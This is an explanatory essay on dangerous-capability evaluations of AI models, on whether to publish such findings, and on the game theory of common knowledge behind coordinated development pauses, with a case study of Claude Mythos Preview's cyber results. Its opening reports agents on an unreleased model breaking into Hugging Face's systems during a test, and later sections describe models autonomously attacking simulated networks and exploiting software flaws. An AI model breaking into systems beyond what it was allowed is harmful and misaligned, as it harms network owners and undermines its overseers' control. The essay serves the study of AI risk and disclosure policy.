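# Public disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities and its effect on coordinated responses

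## What is a dangerous-capability finding, and who can be told about it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and governments and independent groups run them too. A finding is the result of a test or anything serious discovered while the test is running. In the summer of 2026, for example, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

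Someone who holds a finding can say nothing, share it in confidence with chosen recipients, or publish it to everyone. The choice matters because many responses to a dangerous capability require more than one party. Network owners have to patch their systems. A company that delays a release may achieve little if its rivals carry on, and legislators need to know about the capability before they can legislate on it.

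*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for building such tests into the way companies and governments control AI. It separates what a model can do from whether it is inclined to do harm with that ability, and proposes different tests for each. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. A capability finding therefore concerns what harm would be possible under those conditions, and leaves open whether any will happen.

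### One cyber test, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to measure how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out by itself. The network has around 20 machines in four sections. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model starts with no login credentials and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

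Evaluators can measure success by whether a model finishes the whole attack or by how many steps it completes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports both. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. It averaged 22 steps over all ten attempts, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The two measures can leave quite different impressions of Opus 4.6, which never finished the attack but completed half the steps on average.

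Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, because the sample is small. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. Results on *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate benchmark built on simulated networks, also varied widely between runs.

Test results also depend on how much compute the model is allowed to use. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect across seven benchmarks and up to twelve models. It found that a low score may reflect a small compute budget rather than a weak model, and that a fixed budget can increasingly understate what newer models can do as they get better at using long runs.

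Other features of the test push the estimate the opposite way, because the simulated network has no defenders and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access to the network. It does not claim to know how the model would do against a well-defended system. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. There is no particular reason to expect the effects of the token cap and the missing defenders to cancel out.

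A model can also change after it is tested. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had never solved, in 3 of 10. (The same paper reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts; The Decoder had earlier reported 2.) A published statement that a model cannot do something may therefore become outdated while the model still has the same name.

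### From a score to a decision

The number of completed steps does not settle what anyone should do. Companies try to settle this in advance with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer says it will take stated precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies and finds thresholds in nine. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

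OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI then requires stronger security and safeguards against misuse before release. A model reaches the higher threshold, "Critical", if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human help, or if it can plan and execute a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. At that level, the framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. These definitions date from April 2025 and may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company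 was rewriting the document.

The thresholds describe hardened targets, and The Last Ones is not one, so even ten completions out of ten would leave open whether a model could do the same to a hardened system. Somebody has to judge that. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It gave no scores, but it said that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, and that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. Outsiders can understand such a verdict more easily than a chart of completed steps, but they have much less to check it against.

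Most published findings appear in system cards, the reports developers publish with their models to describe tests, risks and safeguards. Developers are reporting on their own products in these cards, which is one reason to have third-party evaluators, such as AISI and METR, test the models too. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens for this work. So an outside evaluator can be financially independent of a developer and still need its permission to see an unreleased model. Shevlane and colleagues consider developers' own tests irreplaceable because internal researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it. The developer will therefore usually be the first to learn of a dangerous capability, and for a while it may be the only one that knows.

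### One finding, four routes

A hypothetical company, Alder, has an unreleased model that completes an attack on a well-defended test network in four out of ten attempts. Two rivals, Birch and Cedar, are training models of about the same size.

Alder may share the finding only with its test team and managers. Suppose Birch and Cedar have each run a similar test on their own models, found a similar result, and also kept quiet. All three companies now know that models of this generation can break into defended networks, and each may believe that it alone knows. This is mutual knowledge, in which everyone in a group knows a fact but may not know that the others know it. An outsider can't distinguish this situation from one in which none of the companies knows. It is also hard to get out of, because a company that raises the subject reveals its own result.

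Alder may instead tell one government. Alder and the officials then each know that the other knows, but Birch and Cedar have learned nothing. If the officials also brief Birch and Cedar, separately and in confidence, all three companies will know the finding, but only the government will know that they all do. That may be enough if the government can order all three to take precautions, since each can obey without knowing anything about the others. A government that can only ask is in a weaker position, because each company will wonder whether the others have had the same request and how they answered.

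With a closed group of developers, a lot depends on the manner of telling. If Alder emails the finding to Birch and Cedar on the blind-copy line, each gets the fact and neither sees who else received it. If Alder presents it at a meeting, each company hears it, sees the others hear it, and sees that the others have noticed this. Within the room the finding is now common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Outside the room, network owners, legislators and developers who do not belong to the group know nothing, and may not be aware that there was a meeting. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has reporting tiers for exchanges between developers.)

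Finally, Alder may publish the finding. Anyone, including attackers, can then learn about it, and anyone can see that everyone else can too. Birch can discuss it with Cedar without betraying a secret. Of the four routes, only publication reaches people Alder never thought of telling. A legislator can ask Alder about the finding at a hearing, and a hospital's head of IT can show it to whoever controls the budget.

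Publishing a finding does not automatically make it common knowledge. Anyone can read a result buried in a long system card, but perhaps few do, and those few have good reason to doubt that others have read it. Readers may also doubt Alder, which has a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that some evaluations present risks in a way that requires little technical understanding, because this would help create common knowledge of those risks.

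Birch's belief about how Cedar views the finding is a second-order belief, a belief about what others believe. Such a belief can determine what happens even if it is false. Birch might be convinced that the new models are dangerous and be willing to delay its own release if Cedar did the same, but go ahead because it assumes Cedar considers the danger hype. Cedar might be making the same assumption about Birch. Alder's report may not help, because both companies already accept its contents and each would need to learn how the other had reacted to it. Game theorists have formally studied how much of the endless chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows" people need before they can act together.

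### What a report gives away

The imaginary finding was a single fact, but a real report can reveal how dangerous a capability is, how to obtain it, and how far ahead its developer is. Each can have a different effect on readers.

Defenders mostly need to know about the danger. After its Mythos Preview results, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, none of which requires knowing how the model works. But the same information may encourage attackers. Shevlane and colleagues warn that public results could prompt investment in weapons programmes or offensive cyber work. They recall the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

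A company that learns it is behind a competitor may rush out its next model and spend less time on safety, a risk that Shevlane and colleagues also raise. They point out that dangerous capabilities often go together with general ones, which makes it hard to report the danger without reporting the lead. Network owners can take AISI's result of 22 steps against 16 as a warning, but Anthropic's competitors can also use it to judge roughly where they rank.

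A finding also includes the method, meaning the prompts, extra training and tools that testers use to draw a capability out of a model. Other evaluators need some of these details to check a result, but an attacker could use them to get the same behaviour from a similar model. Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution about sharing techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop, since an attacker would otherwise have to do that work themselves.

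A developer can try to release one kind of information and hold back the rest. Shevlane and colleagues sketch a policy under which developers tell each other only that a model has passed a certain threshold, set high enough to conceal the details, and share more when the model is released. OpenAI's Astra announcement was something like a public version of this. OpenAI named a level and mentioned "significant advancements" in coding and cybersecurity, but didn't say how anyone would obtain the capability. This approach protects the method quite well but the developer's lead much less, because rivals can learn from the news that a company may have reached a level its earlier models had not, even without numbers.

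Confidential sharing can carry all of this information to people who are able to act while keeping it from attackers, as long as nobody leaks it. Publication therefore needs a justification beyond somebody's need to know, which depends on whether it would lead to joint action that confidential sharing would not. If a closed group already contains everyone whose cooperation is needed, publishing may add only risk. If the parties would refuse to cooperate however much they knew about one another, it may add nothing, or make their rivalry worse. The case for publication looks most promising where many parties are needed, nobody could list them in advance, and each would act if it could count on the others.

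## Why does it matter whether everyone knows that everyone knows?

Companies may all keep working on a dangerous model even if each would pause if it could count on the others to pause too. Game theory helps explain why, and shows when a public announcement helps them coordinate in a way that private messages do not.

### Where the idea comes from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) traces the idea to David Hume, who argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if each knows what behaviour to expect from the others. Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem in 1960 with a couple who lose each other in a department store. Neither can simply predict where the other will go, because the other is trying to make the same prediction. They need a meeting place so obvious that each is sure it is obvious to both.

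The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969). Nobody can think through an endless list of beliefs about beliefs, so Lewis started from a public fact, such as an announcement, from which people can work out as much of the list as they need. On his account, an announcement makes a danger common knowledge if it meets three conditions. Everyone has reason to believe that the announcement happened. The announcement gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it happened. It also gives everyone reason to believe in the danger. People must also know that they share background information and ways of reasoning, so that each can expect the others to draw the same conclusions. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because a belief that people share in this way may be false. A company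 that exaggerates what its model can do may therefore have the same effect on its rivals as one that reports accurately, provided the rivals believe it.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines knowledge mathematically. The definition starts with a list of all the possible states of the world. Each person's information divides this list into groups. The person can tell which group contains the true state, but not which state in that group is the true one. A person knows that an event has happened if it happens in every state of the group that contains the true state.

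Consider a chain of steps that starts at the true state. Each step goes to a state that one of the two people could not rule out if the current state were the true one, and the two people alternate, beginning with the first. An event is common knowledge if it happens in every state that such a chain can reach. (In symbols, if P₁ and P₂ are the two divisions and P₁ ∧ P₂ is the finest division that is coarser than both, an event E is common knowledge at state ω if E contains the group of P₁ ∧ P₂ that contains ω.) Aumann proved that this definition matches the endless list, since every extra "knows that" corresponds to one more step. So a danger is not common knowledge if a chain of any length reaches even one state without the danger.

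### Why announce what everyone already knows?

An old puzzle retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how an announcement can change people's behaviour without giving them new facts about the world. At a barbecue, two diners have sauce on their faces. Everyone can see the others' faces but not their own, so everyone already knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person has sauce on their face, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped their face.

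At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons: "If my face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen only clean faces and known at once that the cook meant her. She did not move, so my face must be messy too." At the second ring, both reach for a napkin. Without the announcement this reasoning could not start, because a diner who saw only clean faces would have no reason to think anyone was messy. Every diner could already see that someone was messy, but until the cook spoke, neither messy diner knew that the other knew it.

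Michael Chwe's book *Rational Ritual* (2001) applies this idea to ceremonies and other public events. *Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, summarises Chwe as arguing that public rituals are devices for generating common knowledge. They help with problems that have several possible solutions, where private information does not help, however accurate. The physical arrangement can matter. People standing in a circle can each see everyone else, and can see that everyone else can see them.

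An event can be conspicuous without being public in this sense. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of residents who each watch an act of vandalism in their courtyard through a crack in the curtains, without knowing that the others have seen it too. By contrast, people who see a prominent advertisement for a new technology standard can tell that many others are seeing it, which matters to anyone who would adopt the standard only if others did.

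### Two companies and one danger

To see how this affects a decision, suppose that Birch and Cedar, the two rivals from the hypothetical case above, are building models with the same dangerous capability. Each can pause or continue. If both pause, they have time to deal with the danger, and each gets a payoff of 4 (a payoff is how much a company values an outcome). A company that pauses alone loses its market and gets 0. A company that continues gets 2, whatever the other does. In the table, Birch's payoff comes first.

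| | Cedar pauses | Cedar continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Birch pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Birch continues** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a coordination game, in which each party wants to act only if enough others do too. If Birch thinks Cedar will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 4q on average and continuing is worth 2, so pausing is at least as good only if q is at least 1/2. If there is no danger, continuing is still worth 2 but pausing is worth 0, so continuing is best whatever the other company does.

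Both companies want the outcome in the top left of the table. But if Birch is unsure whether Cedar even knows about the danger, Birch may not be confident enough to do its part.

### The electronic mail game

Suppose the companies try to solve this problem in private. At first, both think there is a 50% chance that the danger exists. Birch then finds out whether it does. If so, their computers automatically exchange messages: Birch's e-mails Cedar's, Cedar's sends a confirmation, Birch's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops as soon as one does. Neither company can tell whether its own last message got lost or the reply to it did.

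Rubinstein (1989) invented this set-up in *The Electronic Mail Game* to show how far a long chain of "I know that you know" can fall short of common knowledge. With the payoffs above, neither company ever pauses, however many messages arrive. The proof proceeds one message at a time.

- **Cedar has received nothing.** Either there is no danger (probability 0.5), or there is a danger and the first message got lost (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The chance of danger is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, so Cedar continues.
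- **Birch has sent one message and heard nothing back.** Either its message got lost (0.1), or the message arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that its own message got lost is 0.1/0.19 = 1/(2 − 0.1) = 0.526. In that case Cedar has received nothing and will continue. Cedar therefore pauses with probability 0.474 at most, which makes pausing worth no more than 1.9. Continuing is worth 2, so Birch continues.
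- **Cedar has received one message, confirmed it, and heard nothing more.** By the same calculation, there is a 0.526 chance that its confirmation got lost. Birch is then in the position just described, in which it continues. So Cedar continues too.

The reasoning in the last step applies to every later position. A company whose latest message has gone unanswered sees a 0.526 probability that the other company is one message behind, in which case the other company continues.

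If there is a danger, there is about a 35% chance that the first ten messages all arrive. By then both companies know of the danger, each knows that the other knows, and so on for several more levels. Both still continue, and each gets 2 when it could have had 4. A more reliable network would not help, because even if only one message in a thousand got lost, the 0.526 would fall to 0.50025, which is still more than a half.

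Under Aumann's definition, the danger is not common knowledge between the two companies. If ten messages have arrived, one company cannot rule out that only nine did. If only nine had, the other could not rule out eight, and so on down to the state in which there was no danger and nobody sent anything.

Meetings between real companies may not be enough either. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, finds that the failure can persist when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. Developers who meet only in overlapping small groups could have the same difficulty.

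Still, the result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the payoff from continuing were 1.8 rather than 2, Birch would need only a 45% chance that Cedar would pause. Birch could then pause as soon as it learned of the danger, and Cedar could pause on receiving the first message. The proof also requires each company to be certain that the other reasons in this way, and certain that the other is certain. Suppose instead that Cedar sees a 10% chance that Birch pauses whenever it learns of a danger, without considering lost e-mails. After one message, Cedar can put the chance of Birch pausing as high as 0.474 + (0.526 × 0.1) = 0.526, which is just enough to make it reasonable for Cedar to pause. It is then reasonable for Birch to pause after one confirmation. Small differences in the payoffs or in a company's reputation may therefore decide whether a private exchange succeeds.

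### What an announcement adds

Now suppose that Alder, the company with the original finding, announces the danger at a press conference with people from Birch and Cedar in the room, which makes the danger common knowledge. If Birch expects Cedar to pause, it expects a payoff of 4 from pausing and 2 from continuing, so it pauses. The same is true of Cedar. Both pausing is now an equilibrium, because neither company could do better by changing only its own choice.

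It is also an equilibrium for both companies to continue. If Birch expects Cedar to continue, it gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. The announcement made it possible for the companies to pause together, but gave neither a reason to expect that they will. For that, they would need common knowledge of what they are going to do, which is different from common knowledge of the danger. In the same way, Schelling's couple may both know that they are lost and still go to different floors.

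Something else has to guide their expectations, such as a precedent or an explicit proposal to stop on a certain date. With these payoffs, a company's statement that it intends to pause is fairly believable. If Birch continues, it gets 2 whatever Cedar does, so it gains nothing by tricking Cedar into pausing.

The companies may also disagree about how serious the danger is. The main theorem in Aumann's paper is that if two people start with the same probabilities, and it is common knowledge what probability each now gives to some event, then those two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. Aumann admitted that people who respect one another's opinions often still disagree, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic errors. If Birch and Cedar openly go on disagreeing about the danger, they must have started from different assumptions,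 or distrust each other's statements, or not be reasoning as the theorem requires. Announcing the same finding again is unlikely to fix any of these problems.

### Does anyone ever have common knowledge?

A natural objection is that perfect common knowledge never exists. Birch can't be certain that Cedar's representative wasn't looking at a phone during the press conference. If a 10% chance of losing an e-mail is enough to stop the companies from pausing, a 5% chance of inattention might seem enough to stop them too.

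Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, answered this objection with the idea of common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes this, and so on without end. Monderer and Samet showed that a shorter definition is equivalent, and Kajii and Morris (1997) also give it in *Common p-Belief*. It uses the idea of a "p-evident" event, which is one that everyone believes has happened, with probability at least p, whenever it happens. A danger is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that the danger exists. If p is close enough to 1, people behave much as they would with common knowledge.

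The press conference passes this test. Suppose each company, on hearing the announcement, is 95% sure that the other heard it too. Then whenever both have heard it, each believes with probability 0.95 that both have. The event that both heard it is therefore 0.95-evident, and the danger is common 0.95-belief. If each company pauses when it hears the announcement, pausing is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, well above 2. With these payoffs, any probability of at least one half would be enough.

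In the e-mail game, by contrast, the danger is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, even after a thousand messages. Each company thinks the other is more likely than not one message behind, and the same doubt recurs at every level. After the press conference, the only possible doubt is whether the other company heard.

This weaker notion may also be closer to what Lewis had in mind. In *Being realistic about common knowledge*, Paternotte adapts Lewis's account to people with limited reasoning ability and shows that this version is formally equivalent to probabilistic common belief.

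Common p-belief can arise without a public announcement. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) replaces the chain of confirmations with a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages are reliable enough. Suppose that a government agency sends Birch and Cedar one message each, that each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and that both companies know the agency always writes to both. A company that receives the message is 90% sure that the other did too. Pausing is then worth 3.6, so both can pause without hearing from each other. For two companies, a confidential briefing can therefore replace a public announcement, as long as each knows that the other gets the same briefing.

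Two companies that each discover the danger in their own tests are in a worse position, even if the tests are very accurate. Suppose that each company gets a score for its own model, that the scores can differ by up to two points, and that both companies plan to pause at 70 or above. Birch scores exactly 70 and thinks Cedar is equally likely to be above or below 70, so it sees a 50% chance that Cedar will pause. With the payoffs above, this is only just enough for Birch to pause. If the payoff from continuing were 2.1, Birch would continue at 70. Cedar, knowing this, would continue at slightly more than 70, Birch would then need a higher score still, and this would repeat all the way up the scale until the plan failed. A single score that both companies have read does not cause this problem. Kajii and Morris analyse a more abstract case, in which two people observe numbers that differ by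 a small random error. They show that some events which are common p-belief when the error is zero are never common p-belief when the error is small but positive, for any p above one half.

### Do people behave this way?

*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from other shared knowledge. Its four experiments had 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants could work alone for a safe return or join a partner in a venture that might pay more. In one scenario, the joint venture was making hot dogs with a butcher, and it would fail unless the butcher also took part.

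The researchers varied how the two partners learned the day's price for hot dogs. With private knowledge, each learned it separately. With shared knowledge, a messenger informed both of them, and the participant had limited knowledge of what the butcher had been told. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker broadcast the price to everyone. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that about 10% of participants chose the joint venture with private knowledge, just under half with the two kinds of shared knowledge, and about 90% with common knowledge.

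These rates fit the theory only in part. If everyone reasoned like the companies in the e-mail game, limited shared knowledge would have produced no cooperation, but it produced quite a lot. As the theory predicts, though, the loudspeaker made a large difference even to people who already knew that their partner had the information. If Birch expected Cedar to behave like these participants, then on the payoffs above, pausing would be worth about 0.4 with private knowledge, slightly less than 2 with shared knowledge and about 3.6 with common knowledge. Birch would therefore pause only with common knowledge. Real companies have lawyers, investors and far more at stake than the participants did, so the experiments are better evidence about how people think than about how often companies would cooperate.

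People might respond to a loudspeaker without thinking about anyone's beliefs, so in 2026 De Freitas and colleagues used stories and videos to test whether people also understand what a public event implies about other people's knowledge. In one set of videos, two security guards saw a coffee spill, either in full view of each other or while each was hidden from the other. Participants chose between commentators who disagreed about whether each guard knew that the other knew that he knew, and so on for 18 levels. When the guards had seen each other, 89.5% of participants agreed with the commentator who said yes, compared with 17.5% when they had not.

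People therefore infer very deep shared knowledge from public events, though nobody could think through 18 levels of it. The 17.5% were mistaken, because hidden observers have no such knowledge. A company that made this mistake might pause because of a private finding, assume that its rivals must also know about it, and find that it had paused alone.

### When publicity changes nothing

All of this depends on the payoffs. For example, a company that continues while the other pauses might get 5 instead of 2 because it takes the other's customers.

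| | Cedar pauses | Cedar continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Birch pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Birch continues** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Cedar pauses, Birch gets 5 by continuing and 4 by pausing. If Cedar continues, Birch gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Birch does better by continuing whatever Cedar does, and the same is true for Cedar, even though each would get more if both paused than if both continued. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. Announcing the danger makes no difference, because neither company's choice depended on what it expected the other to do.

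Hume also describes two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help to harvest it. The farmer with the later crop knows her neighbour will have no reason to help her once his own corn is in, so she doesn't help him, and both lose part of their harvest. The farmers already understand each other's situation fully, so knowing more about each other would not prevent the loss.

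*Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cooperation in which people help others but end up worse off themselves from cooperation in which they help themselves and others at the same time. Coordination is the second kind, and the hot-dog experiments tested only that kind.

A penalty could turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a coordination game. If a company lost more than 1 for continuing while the other paused, its payoff for doing so would fall from 5 to below 4, the payoff when both pause. Publication might lead to such a penalty if customers left or legislators acted on what they had read. It would then help by informing people who can change the companies' payoffs, whether or not it changed what the companies believed about each other.

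Repetition can also help. Suppose the companies face the same choice every year and each can see what the other did. A company that breaks a joint pause gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year if the other never trusts it again. Pausing is then worthwhile as long as a company values next year's payoff at least one third as much as this year's. The companies need some way to check whether a rival has paused, and repetition will not work if a company expects one year's lead to decide the contest permanently.

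Publication can also make the payoffs worse. *A knowledge curse* points out that discovering a new action can turn a game of joint interests into a prisoner's dilemma. A report that a model can break into well-defended networks could show a reader an option they had never considered. News that a rival is ahead, or close behind, may also change how much a company expects to gain by continuing.

### Which game are AI developers in?

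In *An easy coordination problem?*, an April post on the AI Impacts blog, Grace (2026) doubts the common claim that AI developers are trapped in a race that none of them can leave. Four of the people who seem trapped are Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who are powerful, wealthy and clever, and have all said that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Grace doubts that a pause would fail to happen if they talked it over and all decided they wanted one. She thinks they could probably get others to cooperate and work out how to police an agreement, and she sees no obvious reason why someone couldn't approach China's leader too.

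Grace does not specify payoffs, but her questions make the most sense if the first table is roughly right. If people would all prefer a joint pause and would keep to it as long as the others did, they mainly need to find out that they agree.

A broader argument for optimism does not depend on these particular people. Drivers stop at red lights partly to avoid a fine, but mostly because they know that everyone else understands the lights and expects them to stop. Similarly, if it were common knowledge among developers that a certain kind of system would be disastrous for whoever built it, most of them might choose not to build it without being forced. On this view, the belief that a race is inevitable is itself harmful, because companies that expect everyone else to continue will continue too. This fairly describes the bad equilibrium in the first table. In the second table, however, the belief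 that the others will continue is correct, and giving it up would not change what anyone should do.

The comparison with traffic has limits. Running a red light is dangerous for the driver, so the rule needs little enforcement, whereas a developer that continues while its rivals pause may expect to profit. Traffic also still works when an occasional driver ignores the lights, but if a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, everyone able to build one would have to hold back. Suppose that pausing has a payoff of 4 only if ten developers all pause, and that each independently pauses with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten pause is about 35%. To raise it to 50%, each would have to be about 93% likely to pause. Common knowledge of the danger might therefore be enough for two companies but not for ten, which is one reason why even people who like the comparison with traffic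 usually want regulation as well.

Another objection to Grace's argument is that the people she names are not really the players. Executives who depend on investors expecting progress may have much less freedom to stop than their fame suggests, and companies do not always do what their leaders want. An executive might sincerely prefer a joint pause while the company behaves as though the second table applied. It is also not clear that all the leaders mean what they say about the risk.

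Sincere concern about the danger could even make matters worse. Suppose Birch believes that its own methods would keep a very capable model under control and that Cedar's would not. Birch may then think it would be best for everyone, better even than a joint pause, if Birch built the model first while Cedar waited. Cedar may think the same about Birch. Both would then fully accept a report on how dangerous such models are and take it as a reason to go faster.

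The two companies may also have different payoffs. If Cedar has the payoffs in the second table, it will continue, and if Birch knows this, it will continue too, even though it would rather they both paused. If Birch is unsure of Cedar's payoffs, it will pause only if it sees at least an even chance that Cedar shares its preferences and will act on them. Birch could not learn Cedar's preferences from a published finding about the danger, and Cedar's own statements may be of little use. A company with the second set of payoffs gets 5 rather than 2 if it persuades its rival to pause, so it has a reason to lie about its plans, while a company with the first set has none.

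## What followed the publication of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber results?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in software that most of the world relies on, and that it would not put the model on general sale. Software companies, banks and financial regulators all acted around that time. It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the publication, because some had heard about the model privately and others had already been using it for weeks.

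### The leak and the fall in share prices

The public first heard about the model by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about it in an unsecured, searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. In the draft, which it meant to publish, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. It expected a wave of similar models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond, and it planned to give defenders early access and share its test results to help them prepare. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and blamed the leak on human error.

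Cybersecurity shares fell the next day. *Leak of Anthropic Draft on 'Claude Mythos' Hits Cybersecurity Stocks*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Okta and Zscaler each lost more than 5%, a sector-wide fund lost as much as 6.1%, and about $14.5 billion in value was lost. These figures are second-hand, and share prices can move for several reasons at once, but a report carried by Ubirata Online also links the slump to Fortune's story.

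Particle.news attributes the fall in security companies' shares to a fear that AI would automate core security work, which would threaten their business. Investors who mainly expected more attacks on the networks these companies protect might have bought the shares instead. Investors had only an unfinished draft to rely on, and those who doubted it could still have sold because they expected others to believe it. When Anthropic made its official announcement eleven days later, its partners included Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike.

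### What Anthropic published and what it held back

On 7 April Anthropic published an announcement, a long technical post and a system card. The 244-page card was the first Anthropic had issued for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claims that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Developers had already fixed both.

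The technical post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave each model a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript and asked for working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something it should not. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and some other defences, so a successful exploit would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

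Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues put the new skill down to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, other developers could expect their next models to acquire it too as those models get better at ordinary programming. Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would soon spread.

The post gives much less detail about most of the flaws, because over 99% were still unfixed and describing them would have helped attackers. For some of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document describing the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the document, but it lets readers check later that Anthropic hasn't changed it. Anthropic promised to release each document once a fix was available, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the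 software's maintainers.

A hash proves that Anthropic had a particular file on 7 April, but not that the file describes a serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues admit that readers cannot tell whether the files are empty, and that some of their claims are hard to verify. Their one other check is a review by professional contractors, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level of it in 98%. From this Anthropic estimated that it had over a thousand more critical flaws still to confirm. But Anthropic pays these contractors and sends them the flaws it considers most severe, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

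Anthropic also held back the model itself. Under Project Glasswing it gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Its advice to everyone else included installing security updates faster and using models already on sale to look for flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, the independent developer Simon Willison accepted the case for restricting access.

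### Could outsiders check the claims?

Others suspected exaggeration, and a frightening test result can also be good advertising. Within weeks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provided independent evidence. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack, described earlier, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also gave it "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a target system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. It succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. Mythos Preview failed in the other simulated network, Cooling Tower, but this is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery, because it got stuck in the network's ordinary computer systems.

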